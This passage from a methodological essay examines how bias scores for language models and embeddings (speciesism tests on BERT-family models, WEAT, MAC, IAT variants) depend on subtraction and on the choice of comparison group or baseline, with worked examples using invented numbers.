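The groups were mostly separate in BERT and RoBERTa. On BERT's tree, for example, cow, chicken, pig and turkey are next to each other. The groups were more mixed in DistilBERT and ALBERT, which Takeshita and colleagues attribute to these models' smaller size and weaker predictions. They acknowledge that this explanation doesn't fit RoBERTa well, since RoBERTa predicted hidden words only slightly better than DistilBERT.

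The table gives the five words with the largest change in each direction for some of the names.

| Name | Model | Higher in object sentences | Higher in human sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | BERT | slaughtered, f**ked, stamped, reproduced, ripe | clumsy, mute, sarcastic, psychic, superhero |
| Chicken | RoBERTa | dried, freshwater, semen, polled, harvested | optimistic, sarcastic, romantic, pessimistic, Psychic |
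| Pig | BERT | f**ked, stamped, slaughtered, reproduced, sin | clumsy, sarcastic, mute, cheerful, blonde |
| Pig | RoBERTa | polled, dried, harvested, yielded, peeled | romantic, selfish, optimistic, jealous, arrogant |
| Sheep | BERT | endemic, f**ked, sustainable, perennial, viable | mute, sarcastic, psychic, princess, narrator |
| Human | BERT | ourselves, worth, ours, yours, our | bisexual, Ninja, sarcastic, blonde, lesbian |
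| Human | RoBERTa | extant, extinct, ours, yours, edible | bartender, nineteen, seventeen, sixteen, eighteen |

"Slaughtered" is among BERT's top five words for buffalo, chicken, cow, pig, rabbit and turkey, but among RoBERTa's only for turkey. "Harvested" appears only in RoBERTa's top five, for chicken, pig and sheep but also for deer, rabbit, pike and molly (a small fish). Neither word is in the top five for any animal in the other two models. DistilBERT's top five includes "edible" for chicken, cow, duck, pig and turkey, but also for bear and wolf.

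"Edible" also appears in RoBERTa's list for "human". This is less alarming than it looks, because L measures how much a word's probability changes, not how probable the word is. A word can top the list and still be very improbable, as long as it passes the first filter in one kind of sentence.

Some of the farm words may also appear because "chicken" and "turkey" can mean either the animal or its meat. "She is a turkey who is ___" can only refer to the animal, but "This is a turkey which is ___" can also refer to the meat, so "dried" and "ground" may describe food. This can't be the whole explanation, because "slaughtered" and "harvested" also appear for "pig", even though pig meat has its own word, "pork".

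Takeshita and colleagues considered whether the sentences themselves, rather than the animal names, might produce the results. They dismissed this because "human" did not attract many words of the kind that the animals did. The published lists suggest otherwise for BERT's human sentences. "Sarcastic" is among the top five words for 37 of the 46 names, including "human", and "blonde" and "Ninja" also appear for both humans and animals. Changing "This is" to "She is" evidently makes "sarcastic" more probable after almost any noun. The obscenity in the object sentences does pass the comparison with "human", since forms of it are in BERT's top five for 21 names, none of which is "human".

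### Negative words in the wrong place

Takeshita and colleagues hypothesized that people speak badly of animals when they treat them as things, so they expected more negative words in the object sentences. To test this, they ran the surviving words through VADER, a program that uses a fixed dictionary to rate words as positive, negative or neutral. VADER rated most of the words neutral. In three of the four models, all except BERT, the share of negative words was larger in the human sentences.

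They read this result as a sign that the models treat animals negatively even in sentences that use the grammar for people. But if negative words indicate bias in both object sentences and human sentences, then no outcome on negative words could have counted against the hypothesis. A simpler explanation is that "who is" calls for a description of character, and words for character are more often positive or negative than words like "endemic" and "dorsal". Consistent with this, the object sentences had more neutral words in all four models.

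VADER may have distorted the count. It rates "killed" as negative but "slaughtered" as neutral, so the word the researchers found most telling added nothing to the negative total for object sentences. They suggest that VADER may have a speciesist bias. Whatever the reason for the rating, VADER has the same gap that made them distrust human annotators.

### Pronouns in published books

The second experiment used real sentences from Books3, a collection of about 100 gigabytes of published books. The researchers used software to extract sentences in which "that", "which", "who", "whose" or "whom" refers to one of the 46 names. A native speaker of English checked 50 of these sentences, and the software had linked the pronoun to the animal correctly in 47. For names other than "human", the books use "that" or "which" about 131,600 times and a form of "who" about 45,300 times, a ratio of nearly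 three to one. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the two were about equally common for dogs and cats.

They then hid each pronoun and compared the model's highest probability for "that" or "which", p_object, with its highest for "who", "whose" or "whom", p_human. With H as the set of sentences where the book has a form of "who", and O as the set where it has "that" or "which", the score for an animal is:

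bias = (share of H in which p_object > p_human) − (share of O in which p_human > p_object)

The first share counts the cases in which the model replaces "who" with "which", and the second counts the reverse. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model tends to err by referring to animals as things.

As expected, all four models had negative scores for "human" and positive ones for "chicken" and "turkey". In BERT and RoBERTa, dogs and cats unexpectedly had positive scores, which were higher than those for pigs and sheep. All four models had negative scores for the breed names "persian" and "newfoundland". Takeshita and colleagues suggest that breed names bring an individual to mind, while "cat" and "dog" are general. It seems more likely that the models treated "persian" as a word for a person. In the first experiment, RoBERTa completed "She is a persian who is ___" with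 "atheist", "writer", "novelist", "journalist" and "physicist".

Across the animal names, the scores correlate fairly closely with how often "that" and "which" refer to the animal in Wikipedia and BookCorpus, two collections on which all four models were trained. The correlations are 0.77 for BERT, 0.55 for RoBERTa, 0.81 for DistilBERT and 0.74 for ALBERT. RoBERTa's lower figure makes sense, since its developers also trained it on other text. A model that has mostly seen "the chicken that" will tend to use "that" when the sentence provides little other information.

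The score is again a difference, and very different models can get a zero:

| Invented model | "Who" turned into "which" | "Which" turned into "who" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Errs equally both ways | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Always chooses "which" | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Always chooses "who" | 0% | 100% | −1 |

The formula also treats the usage in the books as correct. Suppose the books use "which" for pigs in 900 sentences and "who" in 100. A model that reproduces every one of these choices treats pigs as things nine times out of ten and scores 0. A second model that errs in 10% of each set also scores 0, although it writes "who" 180 times (90 of the original 100, plus 90 of the 900), nearly twice as often as the books do. The score detects a model that exaggerates or softens the books' usage, but it doesn't detect a bias already in the books.

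### The term that cancels

All the experiments by Takeshita and colleagues measure a difference between object and human sentences, so they cannot detect a bias that does not appear in that difference. The researchers acknowledge this general limit and write that, in particular, "we cannot evaluate words or concepts that are simply associated with animal names".

The reason is clear once the log probability of a word is split into parts, much as the two-by-two table of cosines was earlier. For word w, animal a and sentence type s:

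log p(w | a, s) = W(w) + A(w, a) + S(w, s) + I(w, a, s)

W is the word term, which measures how probable the word is overall. A is the animal-word term, or how much the word gains from this animal in both types of sentence. S is the sentence-type term, which measures how much the word gains from one kind of grammar whatever the animal. I is the interaction, the extra gain from this animal in this kind of sentence. L is the log probability for object sentences minus the log probability for human sentences. W and A are the same in both, so they cancel:

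L(w, a) = [S(w, object) − S(w, human)] + [I(w, a, object) − I(w, a, human)]

In the following example, the probabilities of "slaughtered" are invented and the logarithms are to base 10.

| Animal | Object sentences | Human sentences | Log ratio L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cat | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 1 |

This model fills the blank with "slaughtered" one time in ten for a chicken, whichever pronoun comes first, and almost never for a cat. Yet the chicken scores 0 and the cat scores 1, so under this method "slaughtered" would count as a word tied to the objectification of cats.

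The four log probabilities are −1, −1, −3 and −4, with a mean of −2.25. The animal-word term is +1.25 for the chicken and −1.25 for the cat. The sentence-type term is +0.25 for object sentences and −0.25 for human sentences. The interaction in object sentences is −0.25 for the chicken and +0.25 for the cat, and the signs are reversed in human sentences. L is therefore 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the chicken and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the cat. The animal-word term is five times as large as either of the other two, but it has no effect on L.

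The second filter makes the loss harder to notice. The procedure discards words with an L near the average as insignificant, so readers never see them. BERT's list for sheep does not include "slaughtered". From the published lists, we can't tell whether BERT barely connects sheep with slaughter or connects them about as strongly in "She is a sheep who is ___" as in "It is a sheep which is ___".

The sentence-type term remains in L, which accounts for the spread of "sarcastic" across 37 names. Subtracting the value of L for "human" from the value for each animal would remove this term and leave only interactions, but it would not restore the animal-word term. Keeping the animal-word term requires comparing two animals within the same type of sentence. In the example, the chicken's log probability in object sentences minus the cat's is −1 − (−3) = 2, which consists of 2.5 from the animal-word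 terms and −0.5 from the interactions. Takeshita and colleagues had computed the probabilities for such a comparison in their first step, but they were studying speciesist language, for which the change between sentence types is the right quantity.

Other studies compared words for humans and animals directly. In *Speciesist bias in AI*, Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues (2022) measured how close the words for humans, farmed animals and other animals lie to twenty positive adjectives, such as "friendly" and "intelligent". They used word2vec embeddings trained on three collections of text. In all three, the words for humans were closest to the adjectives and those for farmed animals were furthest away. In *Speciesism in everyday language*, Leach, Kitchin and colleagues (2022) likewise compared humans and several kinds of animals. These comparisons keep the animal-word term, but any association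 shared by all the compared groups still cancels out.

### When an association is a bias

A method that did recover the animal-word term would return every word associated with "chicken", including "hen", "egg", "roast" and "coward". Most of these associations are not evidence of prejudice. The strength of an association does not determine whether it counts as bias, so someone has to make that judgment.

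Definitional links, such as the one between "aunt" and "female", are the easiest to set aside. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, use this distinction in a method for removing gender bias from embeddings. The method leaves words like "brother" and "businesswoman" alone, since gender is part of their meaning, and moves words like "nurse" until they are equally far from "he" and "she". They note that it suggests bias when "nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man". A close link between "nurse" and "woman" is not necessarily biased in itself, because nurses and women are both human, and "nurse" is fairly close to "man" as well.

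This is a good argument for subtracting, but it assumes that the distances should be equal. That is a reasonable ideal for nurses, since the definition of a nurse does not involve gender, but an accurate model would place "slaughtered" nearer to chickens than to robins. Definitional associations are also harder to separate out for animals than for words like "aunt", since one dictionary sense of "chicken" is a kind of meat.

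The link between chickens and slaughter is accurate, since people raise chickens for food and kill them in enormous numbers. In the abstract of their 2017 paper, Caliskan and colleagues sort the associations they found into morally neutral ones (insects and flowers), problematic ones (race and gender) and ones that are "simply veridical", such as those reflecting the actual distribution of men and women across careers. The last two categories overlap, because associations between gender and careers can belong to both. Bryson (2017), a co-author, pointed out in a blog post that the embeddings that carry the gender stereotypes also track real facts, so the same number can reflect both.

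There is a strong case for leaving accurate links alone. A model that did not connect chickens with slaughter would give worse answers about farming, food safety and animal welfare, and it could not explain what campaigners object to. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about people. It argues that a model needs to know that women are associated with shopping to recognize the stereotype, even though the association may seem harmful. The paper calls tests of association underspecified because they leave open whether the output should match the world as it is or as it should be. More than half of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models it reviewed had this gap.

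Hagendorff and colleagues use the same distinction to argue the other way. They accept that speciesist biases in AI systems mostly represent reality accurately, and hold that a system should nonetheless reflect the world as it should be. One of their examples is GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Asked what pigs are good for, it answered "pork, bacon, ham, sausages", while dogs were good for "companionship, hunting, herding, protection". (The question asks about uses, and the prompt had already given "meat" as one of the answers for sheep, so it invited such replies.)

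Hagendorff and colleagues' position is harder to hold consistently than it appears, because for images they want more accuracy. Popular collections of training images mostly show pigs and hens outdoors, although most of these animals live in factory farms. When the researchers tested five image classifiers, all did worse on pictures from factory farms than on free-range ones, and in four the gap was between 21% and 46%. They want such systems to show the grim reality because they think a rosy picture of an unjust situation helps to preserve it. That is a sensible reason, but it makes the verdict on a link depend on how the link affects the people who encounter it, rather than on whether it is accurate.

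Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, showed 959 meat-eaters pictures of a cow and a lamb. One animal's caption said it would move to another paddock and eat grass, and the other's said it would go to an abattoir and become meat in supermarkets. Participants then rated how far each animal had mental capacities such as fear, joy and planning. They attributed less of a mind to the animal bound for the abattoir (d = 0.30, a fairly small effect, against 0.40 in the original study of 66 students). The abattoir caption was realistic, yet reading it lowered people's view of the animal, so an accurate association can do harm.

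In other experiments, however, the same accurate link between an animal and its meat worked in the animal's favour. In Kunst and Hohle's *Meat eaters by dissociation* (2016), people were less willing to eat meat when a menu said "pig" and "cow" instead of "pork" and "beef", according to the University of Oslo, where the work was done. A systematic review, *Consumers' Attitudes towards Animal Suffering*, describes further experiments in which pictures of live animals next to meat made the meat less appealing or increased empathy with the animals.

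The two sets of results may be compatible, because the experiments prompted the association in different directions. Jacobs and colleagues led people from a living animal to the thought of food, while the menu experiment led people from food to the thought of an animal. A cosine is the same in both directions, so an embedding test could not distinguish these cases. The sentences in Takeshita and colleagues' first experiment go from the animal to the word, which is the direction in which Jacobs and colleagues found harm, though none of these experiments used text from a language model.

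Kunst and Hohle also had participants read that cows were "harvested", "slaughtered" or "killed". According to a summary by the research organization Faunalytics, *Meat Eaters By Dissociation*, "harvested" most strongly led readers to separate the meat from the animal, which indirectly reduced their empathy. Takeshita and colleagues list both "slaughtered" and "harvested" as harmful words. But Dunayer objected to words that hide cruelty, and "slaughtered" is a blunt word that "harvested" replaces. If the aim is to avoid euphemism, writing "slaughtered" is better than writing "harvested", but a high log ratio looks the same for either word.

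Demeaning links are a third kind, and accuracy does not excuse them. BERT's obscenities about cats and dogs describe no fact about those animals. Calling a woman a "dog", in Dunayer's example, insults both women and dogs without asserting anything that could be true. The hard cases are links that are both accurate and contemptuous. *StereoDetect* (2025) lists harms that philosophers have attributed to stereotyping, such as hiding a person's individuality and creating moral distance from the group, and adds that even flattering stereotypes can do damage. An accurate generalization can also hide individuality. Bolukbasi and colleagues observe that a positive word like "attractive" can hurt women if it weakens their association with words like "professional". Similarly, the worry about chickens is that "meat" displaces "frightened" or "curious". In a masked sentence, a higher probability for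 "meat" leaves less for other words, because the probabilities of all the words that could fill the blank add up to 1.

The size of a difference score shows none of this. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026) tested thirteen models in Dutch for bias against LGBTQ+ people. It compared people's ratings of how harmful each stereotype was with the gap between the model's scores for a more and a less stereotyping sentence. The correlation was below 0.12 in every model, so harmfulness explained less than 1.5% of the variation in the gap. *StereoTales* (2026) assesses harm in a separate step. It collects the associations that 23 recent models produce in open-ended text and divides them into harmful and benign ones. Every model produced a substantial number of harmful associations.

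For stereotypes about people, this step can rely on raters who recognize insults to their own group. But most of the raters available to judge language about animals see nothing wrong with "slaughtered", which is the same difficulty that led Takeshita and colleagues to use subtraction.

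## The comparison group

Takeshita and colleagues could compute a score for chickens without a second animal, because they compared results for the same animal in two kinds of sentence. WEAT and most similar tests need a second group, and their score measures the difference between the two. Changing the comparison group can therefore shrink the score, bring it to zero or reverse its sign, even when the model's associations with the first group stay the same.

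### One religion against three others

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model is biased against Muslims, and measures how close the words for four religious groups are to pleasant and unpleasant words. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Group | Pleasant | Unpleasant | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Buddhists | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Mormons | 0.17 | 0.23 | −0.06 |
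| Scientologists | 0.12 | 0.32 | −0.20 |

With Buddhists as the comparison group, the double difference for Muslims is −0.06 − 0.15 = −0.21, which looks like a bias against Muslims. With Mormons it is 0, which looks like no bias. With Scientologists it is −0.06 − (−0.20) = 0.14, which looks like a bias in favour of Muslims. All three calculations are correct and use the same row for Muslims. It is an error to report any of these results as a fact about Muslims without naming the comparison group.

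Running all three tests gives the order of the four groups and the distances between them, so the gap between Buddhists and Scientologists can be calculated without another test (0.21 + 0.14 = 0.35). But the tests can't show anything that all four groups share, because it cancels in every comparison. Effect sizes don't preserve the distances, because each difference is divided by the standard deviation for that pair of groups.

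Researchers usually choose the majority or the more powerful group for comparison. This makes sense for testing whether a minority does worse than the people around it, but it is less useful for finding out what a model associates with the minority.

### The same dispute in psychology

Psychologists have argued about this since the early years of the Implicit Association Test. One version measures self-esteem by contrasting words like "me" and "mine" with words for unspecified other people, like "they" and "them". Karpinski (2004) replaced the unspecified others with a close friend. Participants seemed to have much higher self-esteem when compared with unspecified others than with a friend (d = 0.82 for the difference). Another experiment compared the self with Santa Claus and with Adolf Hitler. People scored about the same against Hitler as against unspecified others, but lower against Santa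 Claus. Karpinski inferred that people view unspecified others negatively, so a high score may reflect a low opinion of them rather than a high opinion of oneself.

Pinter and Greenwald (2005), in *Clarifying the Role of the "Other" Category in the Self-Esteem IAT*, reply that a relative score is a problem only for someone who reads it as a fact about one category. They also tested the claim about Hitler directly, on 39 students. Their measure, D, is the difference in reaction times divided by the spread of all the reaction times, and it runs from −2 to 2. The students favoured themselves over others (0.56), themselves over Hitler (0.71) and others over Hitler (0.37), so they did not see others as equivalent to Hitler.

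To test whether "other" was neutral, Pinter and Greenwald compared it with "middle", a category of words like "center" and "halfway". The scores of 41 students showed no significant difference (0.05 in favour of "middle"). This supports their view only weakly, because their argument treats the lack of a significant difference as evidence of equality, which they had criticized Karpinski for doing. They also concede that nobody had verified that "middle" is neutral.

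A category's meaning may also depend on the category it is paired with. The word "man" suggests adulthood next to "boy" but maleness next to "woman". This does not happen with fixed embeddings such as GloVe, where the cosine between "man" and "peace" is the same in every test. It could happen with a chat model that sorts words between two category names, because both names appear in the same prompt.

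Changing the comparison category can also change a practical conclusion. *Smoking and the Implicit Association Test* (Robinson, Meier and colleagues, 2005) contrasted smoking with not smoking and found negative attitudes to smoking among nonsmokers and ambivalence among smokers. Both results matched what the participants said about their attitudes. When smoking was contrasted with stealing, smokers and nonsmokers performed identically, and according to *Moving Beyond the Relative Assessment of Implicit Biases* (O'Shea and Wiers, 2020), the scores favoured smoking. This result shows only that nonsmokers preferred smoking to stealing, so it is not evidence that they approve of smoking.

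### What a relative score assumes about behaviour

Blanton, Jaccard and colleagues (2006), in *Decoding the implicit association test*, examined what researchers commit themselves to when they use a difference score to predict behaviour. They conclude that an interest in relative evaluations imposes a restrictive causal model, and that computing a difference from the observed reaction times may lack empirical justification. Some algebra shows the restriction. Let W and B be someone's attitudes to White and Black people, and suppose that a difference score predicts some behaviour:

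behaviour = k + b(W − B) = k + bW − bB

The two attitudes must have equal and opposite effects. If the behaviour depends only on B, the difference score includes W, which is irrelevant, and predicts the behaviour less well.

An experiment by Meissner and Rothermund, which O'Shea and Wiers describe, fits this argument. Participants took an Implicit Association Test on fruit and chocolate, then watched a short film with either fruit or chocolate to snack on. Their relative scores were unrelated to how much they ate. A statistical model used their errors on the test to estimate their attitude to each food separately, and its estimates for chocolate predicted how much chocolate they ate.

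A related exchange concerned what a score of zero means. Blanton and Jaccard's *Arbitrary Metrics in Psychology* calls a scale arbitrary when nobody knows where a given score places a person on the underlying trait. A score in the middle of such a scale need not mean a neutral attitude. Greenwald, Nosek and Sriram (2006) answered in *Consequential Validity of the Implicit Association Test* with data from about 8,500 website visitors who took a test on George W. Bush and John Kerry around the 2004 American election. People who reported no preference between the candidates had a predicted score of −0.004, which was not significantly different from zero.

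This is good evidence that zero on that test means no preference. An election between two main candidates is an ideal case for a relative measure, since what matters is which one a voter prefers. But the data don't show that zero means a neutral attitude to either man. The questionnaire also measured preference, partly by subtracting one candidate's rating from the other's, so a voter who loathed both equally would have scored zero on both measures.

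Ordinary questionnaires that rate each group separately can reveal warmth towards both groups, which a preference score alone cannot. O'Shea and Wiers analysed ratings of warmth towards Black and White people, collected online in 2018 on a scale with a neutral point of 5.5. About 350,000 White participants gave Black people a mean rating of 7.06 and White people 7.28. The difference of 0.22 is a preference for White people, but both ratings were above neutral. About 58,000 Black participants rated Black people at 8.50 and White people at 6.44, a stronger preference for their own group, again with both ratings above neutral.

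The same data also support the use of relative measures. O'Shea and Wiers correlated several questions with a scale of racist beliefs. A question that asked White participants which group they preferred correlated with the scale at 0.33, while their rating of Black people alone correlated at only −0.22 and their rating of White people at 0.03. One likely reason is that some people rate everyone high and others rate everyone low, which adds noise to a separate rating but cancels out in a comparison. Language models have a similar problem, since some words lie close to almost everything.

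### Tests with one category

The obvious remedy is to drop the second group, and Nosek and Banaji (2001) designed the Go/No-go Association Task to do this. Participants see items one at a time, under a deadline, and press a key only if the item belongs to the target category, such as "fruit", or to a named attribute, such as "good". They do this once with "good" as the attribute and once with "bad", and the researchers compare how accurately they pick out the right items in each round. In an experiment on race, Nosek and Banaji found negativity towards Black Americans and positivity towards White Americans. Either attitude alone could have produced the same score on an ordinary Implicit Association Test.

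Karpinski and Steinman (2006) introduced the Single Category test in *The single category implicit association test*. It keeps the two keys but has only one target, whose items share a key with pleasant words in one round and with unpleasant words in the other. Karpinski and Steinman found the test internally consistent for soda brands, self-esteem and racial attitudes.

Both designs still rely on subtraction. As O'Shea and Wiers point out, each compares responses when the target is paired with good words to responses when it is paired with bad ones. In the terms used earlier for tables of cosines, they compute one row's lean, so they can detect an attitude that two groups share, but not whether a group is close to both good and bad.

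The items that participants have to ignore can also reintroduce a second category. *Go/No-go Association Task*, a description of the procedure, notes that experimenters can have people judge insects in the context of flowers, animals, objects or nothing at all. Using a single focal category does not guarantee that the comparison is removed either. *How to Set Focal Categories for Brief Implicit Association Test* examined a short version in which participants attend to one target category and group everything else together. Tests focused on Coke and on Sprite correlated with each other, and both correlated with a relative measure of preference between the drinks. Neither made a significant unique contribution to predicting what consumers chose.

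Dropping the comparison also removes a safeguard. O'Shea and Wiers describe a procedure in which people press "Yes" or "No" for pairs of words under rules such as "respond as if insects are positive". People are quicker to press "Yes" than "No", especially for positive words, so insects score as neutral even though people say they dislike them and other tests also show dislike. A parallel test on flowers has the same distortion, and subtracting one result from the other removes it. O'Shea and Wiers want more single-group measurement, but they still recommend always including a contrasting category as a check.

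### Formulas for one group and for several

Researchers on language models have faced the same choices. The single-category version of WEAT, which Caliskan and colleagues used for occupations, is the Level 2 score of *ML-EAT* for a single word w:

d(w, A, B) = [mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B

There is no second target, but the formula still subtracts closeness to B from closeness to A, so any closeness common to both sets cancels. When A and B represent groups, as the female and male words do in the occupation test, there is still a comparison group, but it is now one of the attribute sets instead of a target.

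The subtraction in Bolukbasi and colleagues' Direct Bias is less obvious because it happens between embeddings, before the cosine is taken. The measure uses the cosine of a word with a direction such as "he" minus "she". When the embeddings have length 1, this equals the word's cosine with "he" minus its cosine with "she", divided by the length of the direction. A word equally close to "he" and "she" therefore gets zero, however close it is to both.

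For more than two groups, Manzini and colleagues proposed the mean average cosine similarity (MAC) in 2019. Let T be a set of words for all the groups, such as several religions, and let A₁ to Aₖ be k sets of stereotype words. The average for one word and one set is

S(t, Aⱼ) = mean of cos(t, a) over all a in Aⱼ

and the score averages again over everything:

MAC = mean of S(t, Aⱼ) over all t in T and all j from 1 to k

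MAC can also be stated in distances, with 1 − cos in place of cos. It doesn't subtract one group's associations from another's, so an association that all the groups share stays in the score. But the score doesn't show which group goes with which stereotype. Suppose one religion has a cosine of 0.40 with words for greed and 0.10 with words for violence, and another has the reverse. MAC is 0.25, as it would be if all four cosines were 0.25. In a table with two groups and two ideas, MAC is the overall mean, m, which is one of the components that WEAT discards, and it loses the interaction, the only component that WEAT keeps.

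Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, define bias for any number of groups. The groups now supply the attribute sets A₁ to Aₙ, and t is a word that ought to be neutral between them, such as "nurse". They call t biased if it is closer to one group than to another:

s(t, Aᵢ) > s(t, Aⱼ) for at least one pair of groups i and j

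where s(t, Aᵢ) is the average cosine of t with the words for group i. A set of words counts as biased if it contains even one biased word, so opposite biases cannot cancel.

This definition still compares groups, because a word equally close to every group counts as unbiased, but the choice of groups matters in a different way. Suppose "terrorist" has an average cosine of 0.30 with words for each of two religions. If the test includes only those two, the word is unbiased. Adding a third religion with an average of 0.10 makes the word biased, because the averages are no longer all equal. Adding groups can reveal a bias but can never hide one, since two unequal averages stay unequal. However, averages of real cosines are almost never exactly equal, so nearly every word is biased under a strict reading of the definition. In practice, one also needs to know the size of the gap.

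| Score | What it subtracts | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT | Between two ideas and two groups | Links that both groups share |
| Single-category WEAT | Between two attribute sets | Closeness to both sets |
| Direct Bias | Between two groups, within the direction | Closeness to both groups |
| MAC | Nothing | Differences between groups, through averaging |
| Definition for n groups | Between each pair of groups | Links that all the groups share |
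| Average cosine with one set | Nothing | Nothing, but the figure has no clear zero |

### A bias without a mirror image

WEAT has a symmetrical form, in which X goes with A and Y goes with B. Bailey and colleagues found that "person" lies closer to words for men than to words for women. This finding does not fit the form because, if men are the default people, there is no matching category for which women are the default.

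To run a WEAT on this bias, one would need a counterpart to "person", and the choice could decide the result. Take "animal", with invented cosines:

| | Person | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Women | 0.35 | 0.20 |

"Person" and "animal" are both closer to men than to women by 0.05, so the double difference is zero. The test would miss the bias because the same male default extends to animals. If the counterpart were closer to women, the score would be positive, but part of it would come from the counterpart's own association with women.

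Bailey and colleagues' direct comparison takes one subtraction and needs no opposite of "person". But by itself, it cannot show whether words for men are especially close to words for people or are closer to words in general.

### Groups with no natural opposite

Men and women are an obvious pair to compare, as are young and old people. But Schröder and colleagues also require each word for one group to have a counterpart in every other group, with the two words differing only in group membership, as "she" and "he" do. Many groups cannot meet this condition.

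Words that refer specifically to nonbinary people are hard to find. "They" might be the counterpart of "he" and "she", but it usually refers to several people, and "parent" might be the counterpart of "mother" and "father", but it includes both. A test that used such words would measure the model's associations with plurals and generic terms. It is also unclear whether to compare nonbinary people with men, women or both together, and the sign of the result could depend on that choice.

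The counterpart to "disabled" exists but is rare in ordinary writing, since hardly anyone introduces a colleague as non-disabled. *Implicit Attitudes towards People with Intellectual Disabilities* used a single-target test because intellectual disability had no obvious complementary category. Comparing one disability with another is easier but measures something different. One of the original WEAT tests compared mental with physical illness, both of which attract stigma, and included no words for health. Such a test can show which illness a model associates more strongly with permanence, but not how the model represents ill people compared with healthy ones.

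Animals have no single obvious comparison group. Comparing chickens with humans shows what sets animals apart from people, while comparing them with dogs shows what sets food apart from pets. Comparing them with cows cancels out most of what the two share as farm animals. A researcher who wants to know whether a model treats chickens as things might reasonably compare them with tables or tools and look for a lack of difference.

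There are thousands of castes, and they are ranked, so a caste in the middle would probably look favoured compared with Dalits and disfavoured compared with Brahmins, much like the Muslims in the invented table. Nationalities have no single ranking, and 195 countries can form 18,915 pairs. Comparing every other nationality with Americans is convenient, but every result then also depends on what the model links with Americans.

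### Can a score do without a baseline?

All this makes one-group scores attractive, but there is a serious argument that they cannot work. Its premises are as follows:

1. To call a link strong, one must know what value would count as no link.
2. Neither a cosine of 0 nor a probability of 0 is that value.
3. The value therefore has to come from the same model's figures for other words.
4. Judging a group by the figures for other words is a comparison, in which whatever the group shares with those words drops out.

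The conclusion is that a figure for a single group either means nothing or is a difference score in disguise.

The need for a "no link" value is hard to dispute. Blanton and Jaccard illustrate it with an invented scale of height, on which an object scores 8,400. Readers can't interpret that number until they learn that a newborn baby scores 8,060, their father 8,240 and a one-storey house 8,800. The scale adds 200 to the height in feet and multiplies the result by 40, so the object is 10 feet tall. The scale measures height accurately, but a score of zero would mean a height of minus 200 feet.

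Cosines behave much like this scale. A cosine of 0.9 would mean that two words were unusually far apart in GPT-2, where nearly all embeddings point the same way, but unusually close in GloVe. Probabilities do have a natural reference point, the chance of picking a word at random. With a vocabulary of 30,000, that chance is about 0.00003, so a probability of 0.001 for "slaughtered" is thirty times higher. But a common word like "good" is more likely than chance in most sentences, whatever their subject, so exceeding chance is weak evidence of a link with chickens.

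Using the lean instead gives a clearly defined zero, where a group is equally close to pleasant and unpleasant words, but the meaning of that zero depends on the word lists. If the unpleasant words happen to lie closer to all words than the pleasant ones do, even a neutral word will lean towards unpleasantness. The size of the lean is no easier to interpret. Schröder and colleagues prove that its largest possible value depends on the attribute words, which different models embed differently.

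The value does not have to come from other words. Blanton and Jaccard propose linking scores to real events outside the test. Caliskan and colleagues' occupation scores nearly do this, because they correlate strongly enough with labour statistics that one could estimate the percentage of women in an occupation from its score. For most stereotypes, though, no such figures exist, so researchers do have to use other words.

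An association score needs a baseline, but that does not justify the usual practice of using a rival social group as the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's score removes any association the group shares with it, so the risk of missing an association is greatest when the baseline is likely to share it. For example, chairs are a better baseline than cows for measuring the link between chickens and slaughter, because cows are also linked to slaughter.

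### Many baseline terms instead of one

No single term is a safe baseline. Psychologists have tried pictures of furniture and words like "middle", and O'Shea and Wiers suggest made-up words, though they acknowledge that even these may not be universally neutral. Made-up words are also a problem when testing language models, because GloVe has no embedding for a string that wasn't in its training data, and BERT splits an unfamiliar word into fragments that have their own associations.

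A better reply to the argument is to use many terms and see where the group falls among them. Let f(g) be any figure for one group, such as its average cosine with words for slaughter. Then compute the same figure for every term b in a large baseline set and take

z(g) = [f(g) − mean of f(b) over the baseline] / standard deviation of f(b) over the baseline

Suppose that 500 common nouns have an average cosine of 0.10 with the slaughter words and a standard deviation of 0.05. If chickens have 0.30, cows 0.29 and cats 0.12, their z-scores are 4.0, 3.8 and 0.4. Comparing chickens directly with cows would give a difference of only 0.01 and miss the association they share. Comparing each word with the 500 nouns reveals that association, and no single odd noun can change the result much. The distribution also shows how much the cosine varies among ordinary words, which a single comparison group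 cannot show.

The result still depends on the baseline, and its sign can change again with the kind of baseline used. In the invented table, Muslims had a lean of −0.06. If the baseline were 300 words for groups of people, such as "nurses" and "Norwegians", with an average lean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the z-score for Muslims would be −1.0. If the baseline were common nouns of every kind, including "wound" and "debt", with an average of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the z-score would be 0.4.

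Words for groups of people are the right baseline for testing whether the model treats Muslims worse than it treats people in general, but not for finding hostility towards everyone, because that hostility would be in the baseline too. For CLIP, pictures of flowers provided a baseline without people. Reporting results for several kinds of baseline at least shows whether a conclusion depends on one of them.

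A score's position in a distribution is also easy to misread as an absolute level. Blanton and Jaccard warn against norming, which means interpreting scores by their rank among other people's. Greenwald and colleagues, who disagree with them on most other points, give an example. Researchers who use a popular self-esteem questionnaire often describe everyone below the median as low in self-esteem, yet most Americans in that half agree more with "On the whole, I am satisfied with myself" than with "At times I think I am no good at all". The same score could be below the median among Americans and above it among East Asians. Similarly, a z-score of 4.0 means that chickens have an unusually close link with slaughter for a noun, and a z-score of 0 would mean only that the link was ordinary.

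## What a score of zero shows

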